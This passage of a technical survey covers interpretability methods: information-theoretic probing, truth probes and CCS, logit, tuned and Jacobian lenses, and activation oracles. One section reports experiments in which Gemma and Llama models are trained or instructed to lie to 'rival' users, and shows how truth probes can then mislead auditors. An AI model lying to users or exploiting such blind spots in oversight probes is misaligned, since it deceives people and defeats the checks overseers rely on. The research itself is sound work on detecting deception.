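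Description length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. Randomising ELMo's weights above the word vectors lowered first-layer part-of-speech accuracy only slightly, from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### Why an ideal probe would reveal nothing about the model

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether it makes sense to ask if the probe "just learned the task". They define the aim of probing as measuring mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the text, T the label and f(S) the activations, the data-processing inequality states that

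I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the label that the text lacks. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two texts produce exactly the same activations, which is plausible for long vectors of real numbers. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the text from the activations, so the two contain the same amount of information about the label. An ideal probe would therefore do equally well on either. Its score would depend only on how far the text determines the label, so it would reveal nothing about the model.

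On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because a weaker one only underestimates the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, and memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues tested the argument on BERT in eleven languages, comparing its activations with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, they recovered more information from BERT than from fastText in only five languages, and in several others, including Turkish and Finnish, they recovered less. Ideal probes would never recover less from BERT, and they attribute this result to limited training data. For grammatical relations between words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%.

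The usual reply is that probing is about how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation, and they urged later researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that depends on who is doing the extracting. For a family V of classifiers, such as all linear probes, the usable information is

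I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any classifier in V can achieve when it has X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Suppose an activation has two entries that are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether their signs differ. The entries determine the label, but they contain 0 bits of usable information about it for linear probes. If the next layer multiplies the two entries and writes the product into a third, a linear probe can read the label from that entry, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The third entry adds no new information, but it shows that the model has done some of the computation needed to predict the label.

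Linear probes are a sensible choice because a model's own layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices. Later layers could therefore easily read the information that a linear probe can read, but finding out whether they do requires an intervention.

A probe's score also depends on the amount of training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures the information that a probe can extract after a given number of examples. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, this measure gives the earlier result that activations and text are equally informative. With very little data, the probe overfitted to BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than it would have from label frequencies alone.

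Researchers often train one probe on activations and another on a baseline, such as the word vectors, and report the difference between their scores. But if an activation has lost some of what the word vector contained and gained something new from the context, the two changes can cancel out and leave a difference of zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead compares a probe on the baseline with a probe on the baseline and the activation joined together, so any improvement must come from information that the baseline did not make usable.

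### Two labels that agree on every training example

All of these measures depend on the label meaning what the researcher thinks it means. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail for truth probes. Researchers often train these probes where a model answers honestly and then apply them where it may be lying. A score below 0.5 there does not prove that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

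Jayabahu tested this reading with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

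In the main version, each prompt also sets a new code for the answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on these trials to detect the truth therefore gets the same data, and ends up with the same weights, as a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer. Nothing in the training data determines which property the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

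On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which ties their AUROCs together. Take one rival trial where the bit is 1 and another where it is 0. If the probe gives the trial with bit 1 the higher score, the pair counts as correct for the truth and incorrect for the prescribed answer. If it gives that trial the lower score, the reverse holds, and a tie counts as half for each. Every pair therefore contributes a total of one, and

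AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

This holds for any probe trained on ally trials, whatever the model does. A truth score of 0.1 is the same result as a prescribed-answer score of 0.9.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the secret bit, but a researcher with only the ally-trained probe could have concluded that training had erased it.

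An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, so it still carried information about them. Flipping its sign would correct the ranking for rivals but reverse it for allies. The mixed probe has to work for both, and in four of the reward-trained models its direction differed clearly from the ally-trained probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59.

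Ally-trained probes do not always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, they scored 0.815 and 0.969 for predicting the truth on rival trials. These models had lied to rivals about half the time, which looked as if they had not fully learned the game. Jayabahu split the lies by the secret bit and found that each model always gave rivals the same answer, which was false whenever the bit had the other value.

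The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained one about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. The result therefore shows that the bit is recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed training also needs labelled lies, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The experiment also does not show that aliasing is why deception probes in other studies failed on new data.

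The main reason for caution in calling what the probe reads "truth" is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison, such as which of two queues was longer. In a Gemma model instructed to play the game, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But when the test was repeated, the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and three attempts to teach the inferred version by reinforcement learning failed. So no model has yet been shown to lie reliably about an inferred bit while the ally-trained probe fails and the mixed probe succeeds.

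### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher who compares several prompts, checkpoints or models can train a new probe for each condition or train one probe and apply it everywhere. Jayabahu found that this choice can determine the result. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 14 variants of the instruction to lie to rivals, with its weights unchanged. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each variant had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A frozen probe, trained on the ally trials of a separate reference prompt, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

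The largest gap was in one variant, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the standard check on held-out data did not reveal the problem. The model's behaviour does not explain the spread in refitted scores either, since under two variants it lied to rivals equally often, about 80% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

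Refitting a probe for each condition makes it hard to separate changes in the model's activations from changes in the direction that training finds. Freezing the probe holds the direction constant, but then a low score may only mean that the direction does not suit the new condition. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit game to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Reporting both scores makes it easier to tell which change occurred.

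### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

The model has always read the value of the secret bit, but it may have no information about an ordinary fact. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no grounds for treating it as false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) criticises truth probes for ignoring this possibility. A probe with a single direction from false to true must place every statement along it, so a score in the middle could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.

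Researchers mistakenly treat labels of facts about the world as labels of what the model knows. Most also make the mistake of probing only the last token, although the signal may be strongest elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues, for example, found it was strongest at the answer token.

The paper's remedy is a probe with three outcomes: true, false and neither. It has three linear classifiers, each of which separates one class from the other two. Training starts from whole sentences, on the assumption that at least one token in each carries the signal. The method then finds the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and retrains the classifiers with these as the positive examples. A softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off, so that the set of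 labels the probe returns contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has two labels, the prediction is uncertain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with about 22,700 statements on cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" class, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and checked databases and search results to confirm that the names did not exist. Ordinary true-or-false probes often labelled these invented statements confidently as true or false, even when the same conformal procedure allowed them to abstain. The three-way probe was more accurate and transferred better to topics outside its training data.

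This is good evidence that two-way probes produce meaningless outputs for unfamiliar things. It is weaker evidence that models represent "neither true nor false" as a category of its own, because the statements with that label in this data are the ones containing invented names. For the medical statements, the researchers also removed real drugs and diseases whose names did not occur in common text collections. A probe that detects strange names would therefore do well, the same kind of aliasing that Jayabahu describes. Testing real but obscure facts would separate the two explanations, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for more natural examples. Their true and false labels also come from databases, so the mismatch between those labels and what each model has learned remains.

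They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, because the "true" and "false" directions are not exactly opposite. But a third class can produce this result by itself. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the rest at (0, 1), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Yet the difference-of-means directions that separate each of the two from everything else have a cosine similarity of −0.8 rather than −1, because both also point away from the third class.

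### Checks to report with a probe score

A sound probing study should report:

- the score of the same kind of probe on control labels, and on activations from an untrained copy of the model;
- how much the activations add to a simple baseline such as word vectors;
- how the score changes with the probe's size, the number of training examples and the random seed, or a description length as well as an accuracy;
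- which other properties coincide with the label in the training data, and the score on test cases where they come apart;
- for claims about lying, how often the model lies for each value of the true answer, since an overall rate near 50% can come from a constant answer;
- both refitted and frozen scores in any comparison between prompts, checkpoints or models;
- the probe's output on real statements that the model probably knows nothing about;
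- the effect of removing or changing the decoded direction, if the study claims that the model uses the information.

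## Readouts that need no labels: consistency search and vocabulary lenses

Supervised probes need labelled examples, which an auditor doesn't have when checking whether a model is right about an open question. Two kinds of readout work without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth. Vocabulary lenses use the model's unembedding matrix to turn an activation into a ranked list of words, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance.

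### Searching for a direction that behaves like truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Is Riga in Latvia? Yes" and "Is Riga in Latvia? No". One of the two must be true, but CCS trains without labels showing which.

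The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. Suppose that one entry of the activation is always 5 after "Yes" and 1 after "No". A probe on that entry would give opposite scores to every pair without detecting anything about truth. CCS therefore normalises the two groups separately. It subtracts the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, does the same for "No", and divides by each group's standard deviation:

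h̃⁺ = (h⁺ − μ⁺) / σ⁺ and h̃⁻ = (h⁻ − μ⁻) / σ⁻

The entry in the example is now 0 for every text, so a probe can no longer use it.

A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero if the two probabilities sum to one. Without the confidence term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and have no loss. Here are four possible outputs for the pair about Riga:

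| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To get an answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row that gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. The bottom row has the lowest loss, even though its answer is that Riga is not in Latvia. The loss rewards a probe for separating the two texts, regardless of which one the probe marks as true. Identifying the true side requires outside information, such as a few questions with known answers.

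Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged the model to answer incorrectly. CCS therefore seemed to read a model's knowledge independently of what the model writes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed that reading in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They proved that for any yes-or-no property of a question, some probe that tracks the property has zero loss. This probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it does not. Each pair is perfectly consistent and confident, so the loss is zero whether the property concerns the correct answer, a character's opinion or the number of letters in the question.

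The proof allows any probe, while CCS uses a linear one, so the proof leaves open whether the problem arises in practice. Farquhar and colleagues showed that it does. They added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of both texts in each pair, and CCS often learned to predict the word instead of the sentiment of the film review in the prompt. A probe for the word alone would fail because it would give both texts in a pair the same score. The probe must have found a direction that combines the word with the answer, scoring high for "banana" with "Yes" and for "shed" with "No". In another experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probe tended to recover her opinion. Other unsupervised methods, including k-means clustering, had similar trouble.

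Jayabahu found the same aliasing in supervised truth probes, but it is harder to fix in CCS. A researcher with labels can add cases where truth and the rival property don't coincide. CCS has no labels to distinguish the two, and tends to find whichever property is most prominent in the activations.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (AAAI 2026) turns CCS into a test of consistency. It uses matched harmful and safe statements and measures whether the probe's output reverses when a statement's polarity does. It also replaces the negation with a meaningless marker as a control. Across 16 models, the control lowered the scores of models whose representations had seemed well organised and left the others much the same. It helps to rule out probes that ignore the meaning of the negation. It does not answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because other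 features, such as social approval, would also reverse between a harmful statement and a safe one.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Lenses avoid the problem of naming an unlabelled direction, because the unembedding matrix already links directions to words. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described the simplest version in *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. It treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one:

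logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. In GPT-2, the resulting word lists often converged on the model's eventual prediction over the later layers.

The lists are mostly meaningless in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this happens because a layer can store a concept along any direction that suits later computation, and only the last layers have to align with the output directions in W_U. The logit lens fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

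Nora Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They trained a matrix A and an offset b for each layer so that

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This makes the tuned lens a better predictor of the output, but a poorer guide to the steps before it. If an early activation shows that the answer will be a colour, the training objective rewards guessing a likely colour straight away.

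*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was given a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was "Mars". From 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens showed "red", with "Mars" only lower down its list. In early layers, the offset b also accounted for almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens. Since b is the same for every input, that part of the advantage cannot come from reading the activation.

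### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in that paper in July 2026. They measured how small changes to an activation affect the output, instead of training a map to predict the output.

A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes as the j-th number of the activation increases. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

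J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. Because it includes later positions, a direction counts even if it only makes the model likely to say a word several tokens later.

Averaging a direction's effect over many prompts separates what it generally makes the model say from what it does in one context. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a small step along the "spider" direction raises the logit for "8" by 0.9 and the logit for "spider" by 0.2. In most other prompts, the same step raises "spider" by 0.2 but leaves "8" unchanged. Over a thousand prompts, the effect on "8" averages out to almost nothing, while the effect on "spider" remains.

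The readout replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction at layer ℓ that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the average from one thousand 128-token sequences, sampled from text like the model's pretraining data. By default they measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier. Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, but applying it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer and the usual unembedding. A lens fitted on ten prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more prompts improved it modestly.

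Two later papers analyse what this average picks out. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) describes the readout as an expectation over the words the model may produce later. It splits this expectation into predictions about the next few tokens and a sparse set of concepts, and uses the split to recover intermediate concepts more reliably. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which a small change grows consistently as it passes through later layers. If a feature's effects vary between contexts, they tend to cancel out in the average, even if the model relies on that feature.

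### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole of it. Almost any activation is some combination of them, which makes it uninformative to say that an activation "contains" J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by two restrictions. A point belongs to it if

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

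for some choice of k J-lens vectors, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, which they approximate with an algorithm that selects a few vectors. They chose 25 because, at a typical position, adding more J-lens vectors improved the approximation no more than adding random directions did.

The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model computes is outside it, including much of the information about syntax and formatting.

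Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens's top 25 at any one time across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few. After "shark" alone, the readout already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A word in the readout may therefore only be associated with the concept the model is representing.

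### Recovering unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the text nor the answer. The prompts included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. A lens scored well if it placed the concept near the top of its list at any layer.

The J-lens had the highest score on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the two-step questions and larger on arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and on rhymes it recovered almost nothing. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, where the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. So a lens can show the steps that lead to an output without predicting that output well.

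Much of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from including future positions. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens. A model processing "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" well before it is likely to output the word, so a method based only on the next token can easily miss it.

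### Swapping two concepts

To exchange one concept for another, as in the swap from "spider" to "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors for the original and the replacement, v_s and v_t, into a matrix V and calculated

c = V†h, then h_new = h + V(swapped c − c)

The pseudoinverse of V, written V†, finds how much of each vector best accounts for the activation. J-lens vectors overlap, so a dot product with one vector also picks up part of the other. Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.3, 0.4, 7). The dot product of h with v_t is 2.3, but most of that comes from v_s. The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 3 of v_s and 0.5 of v_t. Swapping these amounts changes h to (2.3, 2.4, 7), leaving the third entry unchanged.

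Some swaps changed the model's plans. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of Sonnet 4.5's next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which is good evidence that the model had been using the planned ending to choose that word.

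Arithmetic allows a more precise test, because the same number should lead to different answers when inserted at different steps. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate result 42 for 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swap had only pushed a number towards the output, both results would have been the same. Swapping the operands 4 and 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

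One representation can also serve several purposes. The researchers replaced the model's representation of one country, month, animal or number with that of another, using prompts that each asked for a different fact about it. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Over all 192 trials, the expected answer came first in only 76, or 101 with the swap at double strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. It usually failed where the original concept had already been weak in the lens. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

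The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation. They derived directions for concepts without the lens, from average activations, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. They then repeated two swap experiments, one in which the model names an item it has thought of and one with two-step questions:

| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers (%) | Two-step answer changes as expected (%) |
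| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance of the concept directions in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the two-step experiment. The naming result partly follows from the lens's design, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The two-step result is more informative because the model never has to output the intermediate concept. In that experiment, the rest of the concept direction also lost most of its effect when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

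In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the concept swap was probably not changing the answer directly. But Nanda found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts in an open model, so researchers need to repeat this comparison on each new model.

### What fails and what survives without the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test what the J-space does overall, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt internal steps and not the model's ability to say the answer. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

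Under heavy suppression, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores barely changed on multiple-choice MMLU questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical and extracting answers from a passage. It did much worse at completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. On these tasks it fell well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed far less than on the two-step questions.

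Suppression hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, a lens is most useful when the chain of thought is short or absent.

The boundary between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is less neat than the division Gurnee and colleagues describe between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. Yet performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact itself, but was unaffected on MMLU, where it can choose from a list. The amount of text the model has to generate from inferred content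 may matter as much as the number of reasoning steps. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a task will need the J-space.

A smaller experiment found that the same concept can have different roles in different layers. The model read a sentence that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space's range left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. Removing the concept from later layers made the model less likely to say it under either instruction. The earlier representation seems to help the model suppress the word, and the later one seems to help it produce the word.

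### Limits of the lens

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a single-token name. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", leaving the reader to guess the rest. The researchers partly fixed this with the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and derived a direction that separates them from passages leading to other words. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and its vocabulary still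 has to be chosen in advance. Methods that produce whole phrases or sentences don't need a preset vocabulary, but they require more resources and carry more risk of confabulation.

Even when a lens lists the right words, the list does not show how they relate. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines whether the J-space contains these roles, such as who bit and who was bitten, at all. If an attempt to swap the roles fails, they may be absent, but a weak estimator, a flaw in the lens or a peculiarity of one model could also explain the failure. The paper therefore includes positive controls that respond when a causal effect is present.

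Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Either those layers contain little the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is a poor approximation over so many remaining layers. An experiment that did not depend on the lens gives some evidence that the boundary is real. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the weights. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, close to where the lens becomes readable, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This shows that the model's processing changes at that depth, but a better lens might still be able to read something in the earlier layers.

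Some lists in the middle layers are also uninterpretable, but the study does not measure how many. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, which other methods should test.

### Outside commentary and open models

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small selection of information becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in the J-space's limited capacity and in the way many computations can use its contents (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). They also point out differences. Recurrent loops sustain information in the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. The J-space also has no dedicated units and shares its neurons with all the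 other processing.

After reading an early draft of the study, Dehaene and Naccache questioned whether information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts. They also thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Gurnee and colleagues later added experiments with mixed country names and word lists that partly address both points. They take no position on the separate question of whether any of this bears on subjective experience.

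Most of the detailed results come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot inspect. But the company released its code, and independent work on open models began quickly. Nanda and two collaborators fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts and replicated the study's core claims. In a new but preliminary finding, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, and these tokens seemed to influence how the model interpreted the sentence.

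*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used between 1 and 1,000 prompts to fit lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that also processes images. A single prompt was enough to show a difference in geometry between early and late layers, and 100 prompts gave a pattern close to that from 1,000. This supports the claim that the lens needs little data, but similar geometry does not guarantee that the individual words the lens produces are correct.

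Researchers also have to fit the lens to the version of the model they are studying. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, used ready-made lenses for Qwen and Llama. The ready-made lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version and kept the base-model lens only as a secondary readout.

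## Translating activations into sentences

A lens lists words without showing how they relate. Researchers can get sentences that express these relations by inserting an activation into a language model's input and having the model describe it or answer questions about it. However, the model can also write fluently about details that the activation does not contain.

### Inserting activations into a prompt

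The earliest versions of this method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024), required no training. A researcher runs a model on one text and saves an activation. The researcher then writes a second prompt that asks about a placeholder token, and inserts the saved activation at that token, either in place of its embedding or at a later layer. If the model can interpret the activation, its continuation describes what the activation represents.

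Models that haven't been trained to translate activations into sentences do it unreliably. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that such models scored close to chance on seven text-classification tasks, probably because the models are sensitive to the format of the prompt.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the model to read activations. The training data comes from conversations that begin with a system prompt telling the assistant how to behave, for instance like a pirate. During training, the model receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the system prompt.

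Activation Oracles learn from a wider mixture of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after them. The mixture had about a million examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 GPU-hours.

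The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question. After the second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without further adjustment.

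### What Activation Oracles read

A correct answer does not prove that an oracle has extracted anything beyond the text. It is trained to reconstruct nearby words, so it may recover these and work out the answer from them, a shortcut known as text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name and asked about details such as the person's favourite food.

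For open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles' accuracy was 35%. The oracles recovered some facts that were nowhere in the text, but far from all of them, since the models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found less evidence that oracles read a model's state when they controlled for text inversion in other tasks. They gave Qwen 3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with necessary information missing. From the model's reasoning they collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that do not reveal which version it was solving. An oracle that read the model's state should answer differently for the two versions, but the one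 they tested gave the same answer for 53 of the 54 fragments. In an arithmetic test, it kept guessing 10 and 12 whatever the true answer was.

The oracle did detect some things that the text did not show. When the researchers steered the model towards pirates too weakly to change its output noticeably, the oracle detected the steering, but a language model that read only the output did not.

Another difficulty is that an oracle is a capable language model with knowledge of its own, as the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), also points out. On topics that Qwen avoids, such as the Tiananmen protests, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

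Some of these problems come from the training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that LatentQA's questions ask for details that may not be in the activations, which encourages guessing. They instead have a language model split the target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that might be answerable from the first part's activations but not from its text. This and other changes, such as using activations from five layers instead of one, made the oracles more specific and less prone to inventing details, though they still did so frequently.

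### How natural language autoencoders work

Question-answering readers mostly learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that also learns from unlabelled activations but produces open-ended descriptions. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

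Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes an explanation consisting of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation, and a learned matrix and offset convert its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimises

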